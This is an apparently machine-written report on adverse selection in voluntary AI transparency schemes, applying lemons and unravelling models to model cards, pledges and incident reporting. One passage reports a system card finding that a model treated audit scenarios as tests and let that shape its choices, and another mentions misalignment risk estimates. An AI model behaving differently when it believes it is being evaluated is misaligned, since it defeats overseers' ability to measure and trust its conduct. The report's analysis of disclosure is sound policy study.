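# Adverse selection in voluntary AI transparency and self-disclosure schemes

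## What voluntary AI disclosure schemes are, and what adverse selection in them would mean

In a voluntary disclosure scheme, actors choose whether to publish or report information about their products or conduct. In AI, the actors are mostly companies that train models, but they also include people who make pictures or music with those models and people who see the models go wrong. Governments and researchers rely on these schemes because developers know far more about their own systems than outsiders do, and because binding rules cover only part of what outsiders want to know.

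Companies can decline to take part in a voluntary AI disclosure scheme. If those with the most to hide do so, the scheme may collect a lot of information about companies that were never very dangerous. Economists call a related problem in markets adverse selection, and this report is about how far voluntary AI transparency suffers from it.

### Four kinds of scheme

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe its uses, limits and test results. Longer versions go by the name of system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out on 17 November, has chapters on training data, on the company's own internal use of the models, on their biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, on their capacity to speed up AI research itself, and on safeguards. The developer writes the card and anyone may read it. A developer that publishes no card faces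 no sanction from the practice itself, only whatever customers, journalists and officials make of the gap. (Some jurisdictions now require parts of this information by law, and to that extent the disclosure has stopped being voluntary.)

A label on AI-generated content can be a visible notice or a watermark, which is a signal hidden in the file for software to detect. The label may come from the company whose tool made the content or from the person who posts it. In 2023 the White House began collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies, and sixteen eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight commitments, one of which covers watermarking audio and visual content and building tools to recognise a company's own output. The commitments carry no penalties, and they do not apply to someone who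 makes a fake photograph with software from a company that never signed. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act makes explicit labels compulsory, as *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) notes.

Incident reporting gathers accounts of AI systems causing harm. The best-known public collection, the AI Incident Database, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) described it in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. It covered only tangible harms from systems already in use, so it left out near misses, vulnerabilities and dangers that a developer foresees. Kolt and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in which developers would tell governments about their systems in detail, and would share the parts about risks, harms and safeguards with one another and with independent experts. Only developers that contribute information would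 receive any from the others, a penalty for staying out that is rare among voluntary schemes.

Companies also make public commitments to governments, most recently in the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, according to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They also promise, in much looser terms, to share information about serious incidents. The text contains no penalty for companies that don't sign, or that sign and do nothing. The first-day list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six governments and ten companies, and the statement was still open to endorsements. The list on the Dutch government's site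 has nine governments and nine companies, and no longer includes the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

### From used cars to disclosure

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account of adverse selection, using used cars as its main example. An owner who has driven a car for a while knows whether it is good or a "lemon", but a buyer can't tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which reflects the average car, and the owner of a good one may prefer to keep it. Every good car that leaves the market lowers the average quality, so buyers offer less and more owners of decent cars withdraw.

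Autor's (2004) MIT lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, illustrate adverse selection with a market in which a good car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner. If 40% of the cars are lemons, a car picked at random is worth 0.6 × 2,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 = $1,600 to a buyer, which is just enough to keep the good cars on sale. If half are lemons, that value drops to $1,500. Owners of good cars won't accept that price, so only lemons are sold, even though a good car is worth $400 more to a buyer than to its owner.

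Akerlof's own numerical example has a worse outcome, in which no cars are sold even though every sale would leave both sides better off. Suppose quality x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. At a price p of up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2, and the average car is worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. Above a price of 2, every car is for sale, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer, which is still less than the price.

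Insurance is a closer comparison for voluntary disclosure. According to a textbook Akerlof quotes, insurers should expect adverse selection whenever people can choose whether to buy insurance, how much cover to take, and whether to keep it. Companies can likewise choose whether to join a voluntary disclosure scheme, how much to publish, and when to stop.

Applying the term to disclosure needs care. In Akerlof's examples the bad risks are the ones who take part, as when owners of bad cars sell them or sick people apply for insurance, whereas the usual fear with disclosure is that the bad risks will stay out. The mechanism is the same, though. Actors know something about their own risk that others don't, they are free to choose whether to take part, and their choice depends on what they know. Adverse selection here therefore means a pattern of participation in which the actors or facts that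 matter most for risk are the most likely to be missing. A scheme can be incomplete without being adversely selected, for example if a third of developers published nothing because they were short of staff but were no riskier than the rest.

Whether risky companies join a voluntary scheme or stay out depends a good deal on whether companies can prove their quality. Autor calls the lemons result and its opposite, full disclosure, "roughly inverses". Which one occurs depends on whether sellers can credibly show quality and how much that costs. When proof is cheap, good sellers come forward and buyers start to suspect those who stay silent, which is the basis of the unravelling argument. Without proof, the result is something like the original lemons market. A pledge that anyone can sign gives all signatories the same good reputation, so careless companies gain the most from it, while a careful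 company's extra effort mostly improves the reputation of the group.

### Who joins, what they reveal, what anyone finds out

When an outsider finds no public information about a particular hazard of a model, the developer may have stayed out of the scheme, joined but left out the awkward information, or never run the test. These cases look the same to the outsider, and arguments about transparency often shift between them.

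Most people think of adverse selection here as selection in which companies join, and the names missing from the Paris list are an example. But absence from one scheme is weak evidence about a company. Google and Meta both signed the White House commitments in July 2023.

Selective disclosure means joining a scheme but revealing only favourable facts. Erlei and colleagues argue that AI providers generally have reason to do this, and that a company can choose what to include in a model card to suit itself. But a company may also leave out favourable facts. When Wang and colleagues scored the White House signatories on public evidence, eleven of the sixteen got zero for protecting their model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model). Wang and colleagues point out that a company may guard its weights well and not disclose how, for security reasons.

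Partial information can still help. Erlei and colleagues built an artificial market in which people could hand decisions to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. Showing participants each system's accuracy, while hiding a second score for the quality of its data, improved their choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. The benefit shrank when lemons dominated the pool. The experimenters also decided which score to show, whereas a real provider decides for itself and would presumably pick the more flattering one.

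The third possibility, that nobody looked, gets the least attention. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong user cheema (2026) criticises the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the card, in 43% of automated audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. cheema objects that the results are incomplete, which is a point about revealing, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic made such an estimate and withheld it or never made one.

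Companies also have an incentive not to test for dangers. A company that measures a danger must then publish the result or knowingly hide it, while one that never measures can truthfully say it has found nothing. Often, though, companies will skip tests because good ones are hard and expensive. Whatever the reason, missing tests need a different remedy from low participation or selective reporting. Getting more companies to sign does not stop them from choosing which results to put in a card, and auditing every statement in the card will not reveal dangers that nobody tested for.

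### Coverage by count and coverage by risk

Risk-weighted coverage is the share of total risk that falls inside a scheme, calculated as the risk its members carry divided by the risk all actors carry. Counting members is an easier way to judge a scheme, but it gives a signature from Synthesia, which makes AI video presenters, the same weight as one from OpenAI.

If seven of ten developers disclose and the other three carry 60% of the total risk, the scheme covers 70% of developers but only 40% of the risk. The average non-discloser carries 20% of the total risk and the average discloser just under 6%, so non-disclosers are about three and a half times as risky on average. This gap is an example of adverse selection in joining. If only the three riskiest developers disclosed instead, the scheme would cover 60% of the risk with just 30% of developers.

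This arithmetic holds only if each member discloses all of its risk. If the seven members disclose only half of theirs, because they leave things out or never check, coverage by risk falls from 40% to 20% with the same membership.

Nobody knows the weights this measure requires. A developer's risk is hard to judge when it discloses nothing, so estimates have to rely on stand-ins such as the computing power used in training, the number of users, or outsiders' own tests of the model. The weights also depend on the type of harm. A small company with a popular image generator might account for very little of the danger from cyberattacks but much of the danger from fake photographs. The measure is therefore more useful for judging whether the biggest risks come from developers inside or outside a scheme than for producing a percentage.

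### Cooperative developers and low-risk developers

A developer can be both highly cooperative and high-risk. Cooperation here means how readily it joins a scheme, reveals information and accepts scrutiny. Its risk depends on what its models can do, who can access them and how well the safeguards hold, so a company's willingness to publish doesn't show that its models are low-risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories in Paris, have disclosed risks from their own models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model that rating, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026). In expert-led testing, the model found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. Both GPT-6.2 models have the same rating, along with a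 "High" rating for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. In it, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left it less certain.

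None of this proves that companies which disclose are riskier than companies which don't. The public knows about Astra's abilities partly because OpenAI tested for them and published the results, and a model from a developer that discloses nothing might do as well on the same tests. A capability rating also doesn't account for safeguards added later. Anthropic, for instance, gives only vetted users direct access to Mythos. And plenty of uncooperative developers are surely harmless, such as a small firm with a narrow product that has never considered writing a card. A scheme can therefore attract cooperative actors without missing the risky ones.

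### Four views

One view is that audiences treat a missing disclosure as a sign of risk, so all but the worst firms end up disclosing. A second is that risky firms stay silent or don't join, because silence hurts them less than the truth would. A third is that risky firms join in order to look safe without being so. A fourth is that voluntary schemes reach the firms that matter, because a few large, visible developers account for most of the risk and have their own reasons to take part.

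These views are not all rivals, and different schemes may bear out different ones. They part on questions that evidence can at least partly settle:

- Does the audience notice that something is missing, and does it think worse of whoever left it out?
- Can anyone check what a member discloses, or is a false or empty statement as good as a true one?
- What does joining cost a risky developer, compared with a careful one?
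- Is the risk concentrated in a few well-known companies, or spread among many that nobody is watching?
- Do developers know their own risks well enough to hide them?

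## The view that silence exposes the risky

On the most optimistic of the four views, governments don't need to require disclosure, because companies with something to hide reveal themselves by staying silent. The riskiest developers might still stay out of a scheme, but everyone would know who they were.

Viscusi (1978) made an early version of the argument in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*. Owners of good cars in Akerlof's model could only withdraw them from sale, but sellers in Viscusi's model, which he illustrates with examples from the labour market, can get a certificate of quality instead. The best sellers do so first. This lowers the average quality of those without a certificate, which gives the next best a reason to get one too, so the process "unravels from the top down". The arithmetic is much like Akerlof's, except that good sellers leave the uncertified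 group rather than the market.

### How silence unravels

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0, the most dangerous, to 100, the safest. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. Customers know this distribution but not any individual developer's score, and they pay more for a safer product.

If nobody discloses, customers value every developer at the average, 50. A developer with a score of 80 would do better to publish, because customers would then value it at 80. So would every other developer above 50, so they all publish. The silent developers now have scores between 0 and 50, and customers value them at 25. A developer with a score of 40, which benefited from silence when customers valued it at 50, now does better by publishing. As more developers publish, customers value the silent ones at 12.5, then at 6.25, and after seven rounds only developers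 with scores below 0.8 are still silent.

The rounds illustrate the logic, but disclosure doesn't have to happen in rounds. Suppose customers assume that a silent developer has a score of s. Every developer above s publishes, so the silent ones have scores between 0 and s, with an average of s/2. The customers' assumption is therefore correct only if s = s/2, which means s = 0. The argument also holds when scores aren't evenly distributed. In any silent group whose scores differ, the best developer is above the average and so gains by publishing.

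Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalized the argument. He thought the case of many competing sellers was fairly obvious, because good sellers would hurry to distinguish themselves from bad ones, so he analyzed the harder case of a monopolist selling to people who have never dealt with it before and never will again. He had new products in mind, where buyers know least and one firm may have the market to itself for a while. A developer releasing a model with a capability no earlier model had is in much the same position.

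In Grossman's model, a monopolist sells boxes that hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. It can't lie about the number, but it can be vague or say nothing. If it says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six. Buyers can work this out without any experience of the seller, as long as they understand what it wants.

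The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a good seller and a bad one make the same vague statement, so buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will then pay a price between what the two products are worth. That is less than the good seller's product is worth, and the good seller could get the full amount by stating its exact quality. It will therefore do so, which contradicts the assumption that both sellers make the same statement.

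This reasoning applies to selective disclosure as well as silence. If a model card reports tests for help with biological weapons but leaves out tests for cyberattacks, a reader following Grossman would assume that the cyber results are as bad as they could be. Under his assumptions, a developer gains nothing by joining a scheme and leaving out unfavorable results.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached essentially the same result with what he called a persuasion game. Someone with a stake in a decision tries to sway whoever is making it, as when a salesman talks to a customer or a company reports to its regulator. The interested party can conceal facts it knows but can't misreport them. The decision-maker responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the interested party does best to disclose everything.

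Milgrom had to exclude the possibility that the buyer ignores all reports and the salesman makes only useless ones. Neither can do better by changing course alone, since the salesman gains nothing by informing a buyer who ignores him, and the buyer loses nothing by ignoring useless reports. Milgrom called this unnatural, arguing that a buyer who received precise and relevant information would use it. That seems right for someone buying a furnace, but less obviously right for someone who uses a chatbot to write emails and comes across a page about its ability to find software vulnerabilities.

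Later surveys start from full disclosure and devote much of their discussion to why it doesn't happen. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, returns to persuasion games and asks when to expect sellers to report everything relevant, and whether they will test too little or too much when testing costs money. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, begin their theoretical issues with the question of why unravelling doesn't lead sellers to disclose.

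### What has to be true for it to work

Grossman and Milgrom both rely on verifiable disclosure, meaning that a seller can withhold information but not fake it. Grossman's examples are the number of oranges in a box and the weight of a diamond, which a third party can easily check after the sale. A doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor is too vague to check. A benchmark score that outsiders can reproduce is fairly similar to the diamond example. A signature on the Paris Call shows only that the company signed, so the argument applies much better to model cards than to pledges.

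Even a checkable certificate may sometimes be wrong. According to *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification*, De and Nabar argued in 1991 that imperfect certification prevents complete unravelling, although good and bad sellers can still separate once the model includes buyers' decisions whether to buy.

Disclosure also has to be free, or nearly so. Grossman says his theorem fails when disclosure is costly. An AI developer has to pay to run the tests and write them up, and also gives away secrets. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models laboratories that withhold even verified warnings of danger, because competitors can learn something from a warning about how far the laboratory's research has got.

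The audience also has to know that the seller has the evidence. In Grossman's model, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom makes the stronger assumption that buyers can check a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He suggested a variant in which the number of facts the seller holds varies and buyers can't verify it, but left that for others to study. In some later models of this kind, the unravelling stops partway.

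Milgrom's assumption is a serious problem for incident reports. A developer that has had no incidents would like to prove it, but no document can show that nothing happened. Outsiders can't distinguish its record from that of a developer that left its incidents out. A developer that never ran a test is in a similar position. Scepticism could help here, because developers with safe models would have a reason to run the test if customers treated not testing as harshly as a bad result.

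The audience must also be sceptical enough to keep lowering its estimate of silent developers as others publish. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, suppose customers keep rating silent developers at 50 however many others publish. Developers above 50 disclose and those below 50 stay silent, so even the worst developer is rated as average. How people actually interpret silence is a question for experiments.

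Even sceptical readers may have limited time. Milgrom analysed a version of his game in which the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the most favourable ones. If readers will look at only two results, a developer with test scores of 90, 80, 60, 30 and 10 will show the 90 and the 80. So will a developer with scores of 90, 80, 75, 70 and 65. Sensible readers will correctly infer that the three hidden results are no better than 80, but they can't tell the two developers apart. System cards are long, and most people who rely on one will read a summary that the developer wrote.

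### When proof is too expensive

Grossman had a fallback for cases where sellers can't cheaply prove quality. They can offer to pay if the product fails.

Suppose an AI system is worth $100,000 to a customer if it works and $40,000 if it fails. A full warranty pays the $60,000 difference, so the customer gets $100,000 of value either way and will pay up to that much. A developer whose system fails 5% of the time can expect to pay out $3,000 and keep $97,000. One whose system fails 30% of the time can expect to pay out $18,000 and keep $82,000.

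Now suppose a developer offers a lower price of $95,000 with a warranty of only $20,000. The reliable developer wouldn't make this offer, because it would expect to keep $94,000, less than it makes with a full warranty. The unreliable one would expect to keep $89,000, more than it makes with a full warranty. Customers can therefore infer that the offer comes from the unreliable developer. They refuse it because that developer's system, with this warranty, is worth only $88,000 to them on average.

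Buyers read a limited warranty, like silence, as a sign of low quality, and Grossman showed that sellers of every quality end up offering full warranties. These protect customers but don't reveal which developers are risky, because every developer offers the same contract. Customers with full warranties don't need to know, but a regulator trying to find the dangerous developers would learn nothing from the contracts. A customer warranty also doesn't protect bystanders, and it is worth only as much as the developer can pay, which may be too little to cover a catastrophe.

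### The case against a mandate, and its author's doubts

Grossman therefore concluded that if disclosure or warranties cost nothing, the government has no role in encouraging them. He still assumed laws against lying, but opposed also requiring sellers to disclose particular facts.

He also thought such a requirement could do harm. Disclosure laws tend to cover everything "material" to a buyer, and a seller who fears a lawsuit will disclose an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant. Buyers then have to dig through it, and the disclosures may become too noisy to reveal quality. This is a serious concern for proposals to mandate longer system cards.

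But in a footnote Grossman allowed that a mandate appears to help when buyers don't know what to ask. A house can have so many possible defects that certifying the absence of each one would be absurd, and it is cheaper to make the seller disclose the ones it knows about. A frontier AI model is much more like a house than a diamond. Customers can ask about hazards that people have already thought of, but the developer may have found one in testing that no outsider would know to ask about. Grossman also told readers to treat his policy conclusion with "extreme caution", since search and disclosure usually cost something.

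### Who would read the silence

For the argument to apply to AI, some of the audience must be able to reward or penalize developers, but the general public wouldn't have to read the disclosures. A hospital choosing between two models could treat a missing safety report as a bad one and buy the other model. An insurer could charge a silent developer more, an investor could decline to fund it, and a regulator with few inspectors could inspect it first. They could easily identify developers that stayed out of the scheme, because their names would be missing from the list of participants.

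An official might infer from a developer's silence that its model is dangerous, but not whether the danger lies in cyberattacks or in biology. The people who have to prepare for the danger need to know which.

In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) make the fullest case that commercial audiences can fill this role. They start from financial risk rather than silence. They regard companies' uncertainty about how to measure the risks of adopting AI as a market failure that holds back adoption and leaves harms unpriced. They propose four kinds of institution to make risky AI more expensive.

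Insurers would charge according to risk, insist on certain precautions and refuse to cover some uses. The precedent is cyber insurance, where firms with weak security pay higher premiums or can't get a policy at all. Auditors would check developers' claims and could look at confidential material without publishing it, which would help protect trade secrets. Such checks are needed because some research practices can misrepresent what AI systems can do, and Tomei and colleagues cite a catalogue of 43 questionable ones.

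Procurement rules are the most direct of the four, because a supplier that doesn't meet a large buyer's conditions doesn't get the contract. The US Department of Defense already does this for cybersecurity, with three tiers of requirements and compulsory checks. Tomei and colleagues suggest similar risk benchmarks for AI. Finally, investors would examine a developer's testing and legal exposure before putting money in.

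These professional readers have a big advantage over Grossman's apple buyers because they can ask questions. An insurer can send a questionnaire and easily see which answers are blank, without having to notice that something is missing from a model card and work out why. Tomei and colleagues want standard disclosures partly so that people without AI expertise can compare companies. Their proposed list includes quarterly spending on computing power, broken down by stage of training and safety work, and the scale, frequency and outcomes of adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

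It is less clear that investors will treat missing information as bad news. Tomei and colleagues value an investment as its expected return minus a penalty for risk:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how much the return might vary, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. They then let λ depend on how much information is missing, I:

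λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I)

Missing information makes investors more cautious if s is positive, as the unravelling argument requires, and bolder if s is negative. A project with an expected return of $10 million, a σ of $8 million and a λ₀ of 0.5 is worth $6 million with full information. With I = 1 and s = 0.5, its value drops to about $3.4 million, so the developer has good reason to disclose. With s = −0.5, it rises to about $7.6 million, and the developer does better by keeping quiet. Tomei and colleagues think both cases can occur and note that investors have little aversion to risk during periods of AI hype. Investors, one of the audiences that should punish silence, may therefore reward it when investment is heavy.

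The historical examples given for this view do not prove it. Owners of commercial property put on new roofs after insurers raised premiums in places prone to natural disasters, but insurers already knew where the buildings were. The video-calling company Zoom brought in outside security auditors when its weaknesses were already under scrutiny, and investors pressed BP for fuller disclosure after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. In each case, people were responding to risks they already knew about. NASA's Apollo programme is a closer match for the argument, because NASA told its contractors in advance what safety and reliability standards they had to meet.

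Tomei and colleagues warn that heavy disclosure requirements could cripple start-ups, and cite an estimate that tripling a start-up's compliance costs could turn a 13% operating margin into a 7% loss. They want requirements to vary with company size, though they don't claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society. Varying the requirements seems sensible, but it makes silence harder to interpret, since a small developer without a safety report may be dangerous or may just be short of money.

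I think the biggest difficulty is that much of the danger from AI falls on people who aren't customers. Unravelling only works if the audience rewards the quality in question, so this problem would remain even if every customer read silence correctly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent, where much of the harm falls on the victim. According to the same report, companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A customer may conclude that a silent developer's model is dangerous to strangers and buy it anyway because it is cheap and works well. Insurers take harm to strangers into account only to the extent that those strangers can successfully sue.

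Regulators and government buyers can take bystanders into account, but a developer has little reason to disclose to them unless they have something it wants. A defence contractor will probably fill in the disclosure form because it wants government contracts. A developer that lets anyone download its model for free, and has no insurer or government customers, may not care what officials conclude from its silence.

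## The view that the risky stay silent or stay out

Since the early 1980s, economists have relaxed one by one the assumptions behind unravelling, and found that the sellers who would stop disclosing are mostly those with the worst quality. People who hold the second view of voluntary schemes expect the same of risky AI developers.

A slightly modified version of the unravelling example helps compare these models. Developers' safety scores are now spread evenly from 0 to 1, and customers pay each developer whatever they believe its score to be. A developer prefers silence if its score is below the disclosure threshold, T. If every developer below T stays silent, their average score is T/2. Under the assumptions of the unravelling argument, T falls to 0 and everyone discloses.

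### The cost of disclosing

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), made disclosure cost something. If the cost is c, a developer with score x keeps x − c when it discloses. The general condition for the threshold, as Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets it out, is

T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

The right-hand side is the average score of developers at or below the threshold, which is T/2 here. So T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

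A cost of 0.2 therefore keeps the bottom 40% of developers silent. A developer with a score of 0.3 would keep 0.1 by disclosing, but it gets 0.2 by staying silent because customers value it at the average of the silent group. If the cost reaches 0.5, not even the best developer gains by disclosing. If a developer's risk is 1 minus its score, a scheme with a cost of 0.2 covers 60% of developers but only 36% of the total risk.

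Disclosure can expose a developer to lawsuits, in addition to the price of testing and the loss of secrets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a developer that delays a release for more testing may also lose market share to a less cautious one. A large company can easily pay for a test report, so lawsuits and competitors probably explain its silence better than the price of testing does.

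However, a disclosure cost doesn't always stop the unravelling. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that everyone may still disclose if extremely bad outcomes are common enough. Customers would then group a silent firm with the worst ones, so the firm would accept a moderate cost to avoid this. The result could apply to AI, where the worst outcomes are very bad, but only if customers expect to bear the losses.

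Bertomeu and colleagues also let the cost of disclosure differ between firms, and only the firm knows its own cost. A firm with bad news and a low cost may then disclose, while a firm with good news and a high cost keeps quiet, so silence is still a bad sign but a weaker one. They tested this on companies' earnings forecasts and found many negative surprises, which a single fixed cost can't explain.

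In Jovanovic's model, firms disclose more than is good for society, and the best policy is to subsidise sales without disclosure rather than to require disclosure. In the example, where disclosure costs 0.2, the 60% of developers that disclose spend an average of 0.12 per developer in the market, but the average price remains 0.5. The spending only moves income from worse sellers to better ones. Jovanovic warned that the result seems to depend on special features of the model, especially that nobody can lie. It also wouldn't apply to information that helps someone prevent harm, such as a warning about a software vulnerability that people can then patch.

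### Developers without evidence

Dye, in 1985, and Jung and Kwon, in 1988, kept disclosure free but assumed that some firms have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Suppose 25 of every 100 developers never ran the relevant test. Their average score is 0.5, like that of developers in general. The other 75 know their scores, and those below T stay silent. That makes 75T silent developers with an average score of T/2. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent developer at

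(25 × 0.5 + 75T × T/2) / (25 + 75T)

A developer exactly at the threshold gets the same whether it discloses or not, so this value must equal T. Multiplying out gives 3T² + 2T − 1 = 0, which factors as (3T − 1)(T + 1) = 0, so the only positive solution is T = 1/3.

So 25 developers hide scores below a third, and they do it among 25 others that have no score to hide. Half of the silent developers are concealing bad news, and customers don't know which half. Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, explains this as customers giving silent firms some benefit of the doubt, which firms with bad news then exploit. The general condition in Jiang's lecture notes is

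p(µ − T) = (1 − p) ∫F(x)dx

where p is the share of firms without evidence, µ is the average score, F(x) is the share of firms scoring below x, and the integral runs from the lowest score up to T. If half of developers have no evidence, the threshold rises to 0.41, and only 29% of silent developers are hiding anything. The less testing an industry does, the more comfortable it is to sit on a bad result.

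Smith suggests that cost is the likelier reason for a company's silence if it obviously has the information, and that the missing-evidence model fits better if outsiders don't know whether it does, as with a drug company whose trial results arrive at unknown times. An AI developer knows how much computing power it used in training, so if it doesn't disclose the figure, cost is probably the reason. It is much harder for outsiders to know whether the developer has tested its model's ability to help with a particular kind of cyberattack.

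Firms also decide whether to gather the evidence. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a firm that starts out not knowing how dangerous its product is and can pay to find out. Customers think worse of silent firms and buy less from them, but only up to a point, because a silent firm may never have investigated the risk. A developer that stays silent about a bad test result therefore benefits when other developers skip the test.

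Outside testing gives developers of risky models more reason to disclose. According to Jiang, firms are more likely to release bad news after bad news comes out from another source, such as a competitor. If independent researchers publish a weakness in one company's model, customers will think worse of similar models whose developers have published nothing, so those developers lose less by disclosing.

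### Readers who overlook silence

Hirshleifer, Lim and Teoh (2004), in *Disclosure to an Audience with Limited Attention*, assume that disclosure is free and every firm is informed, but that some readers don't think about what is missing. Suppose half of customers take a silent developer to be average, at 0.5, and the other half sceptically value it at T/2. If what the developer earns depends on the average opinion, then

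T = ½ × 0.5 + ½ × T/2

so T = 1/4 + T/4, and T = 1/3. The bottom third stay silent.

More generally, if a share a of customers is sceptical, T = (1 − a)/(2 − a). With no sceptics, T is 0.5, so the bottom half of developers stay silent. When 90% of customers are sceptical, only the bottom 9% do. This explanation therefore accounts for widespread silence only if many customers are not sceptical.

Hirshleifer and colleagues give the example of an experimental antidepressant that Pfizer praised in its 2001 annual report. Analysts came to suspect that the company had dropped the drug, but nobody confirmed this until 2004, when journalists asked. Some readers evidently noticed the silence, but it took them years and they still couldn't be sure what it meant.

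Firms can also disclose more when some readers ignore what they publish. If half of customers overlook silence and half also overlook published scores, every firm discloses, because a bad score does no more damage than silence. Hirshleifer and colleagues connect this with a finding by DellaVigna and Pollet that companies are much more likely to announce bad earnings on Fridays, when investors pay less attention. For the same reason, a developer might put an awkward test result deep inside a long system card. That still counts as disclosure and is useful to the few people who read that far.

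### How the causes add up

These problems can occur together. For cost and missing evidence combined, Bertomeu and colleagues give an equation which, for scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, becomes

p(0.5 − T + c) = (1 − p)(T²/2 − cT)

We can add naive readers by averaging their opinion with the sceptics', as before. The table uses the same numbers as the examples above.

| What changes | Threshold | Developers that stay silent |
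|---|---|---|
| Disclosure costs 0.2 | 0.40 | 40% |
| A quarter have no evidence | 0.33 | 50% |
| Half of readers take silence as average | 0.33 | 33% |
| Cost and missing evidence | 0.56 | 67% |
| All three | 0.64 | 73% |

With all three problems, even a developer with a better-than-average score of 0.6 stays silent. The selection is still strong, since silent developers score 0.38 on average and disclosers 0.82. But an official who investigated every silent developer would now have to look at almost three quarters of the industry. The numbers are only illustrative, but in real schemes too, several modest obstacles can stop most developers from disclosing.

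A good objection to these models is that companies publish bad news more often than the models can explain. Smith mentions two likely reasons. Managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, and they may fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. Both reasons seem stronger for a large AI developer that expects to be in business for decades than for a small one that may not survive the year.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

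Customers may not pay much for the safety of strangers. Suppose they give it a weight w in the cost model, so that a score of x adds only wx to what they pay. The threshold condition becomes wT − c = wT/2, which gives T = 2c/w. With a cost of 0.2 and a weight of 1, the bottom 40% stay silent, as before. With a weight of 0.5, the bottom 80% do. At 0.4 or below nobody discloses, because customers value safety too little for disclosure to be worth its cost, even to the safest developers. This last outcome isn't really adverse selection, since the safest developers are as silent as the most dangerous.

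Customers with Grossman's full warranties didn't need to know a product's risk, and Polinsky and Shavell find the same where the law makes firms compensate customers for any harm. In both cases the firm pays for the harm, so its prices reflect the danger. But when an AI system harms a stranger who can't successfully sue, neither the developer nor the customer pays.

When a developer releases a model that makes cyberattacks easier, for example, victims and institutions bear most of the costs, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gan (2026) makes the same point about catastrophe in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. A laboratory that speeds up benefits commercially from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger it adds.

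Markets reward some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so agencies will pay for a safer model. Even then, the company that supplies the underlying model may invest too little in safety, because it receives only part of the benefit. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and models smaller errors, where the case for relying on customers is strongest.

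Disclosing a danger may sometimes even attract customers. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that developers often benefit from claiming that their models are more powerful than others. The ability to find software vulnerabilities, for example, makes a model dangerous to strangers but also valuable to a security company. Developers may therefore be more willing to disclose a dangerous capability than a broken safeguard, which doesn't appeal to customers.

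### Warnings that help a rival

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. Competitors also learned from the announcement that Anthropic had a model capable of this. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

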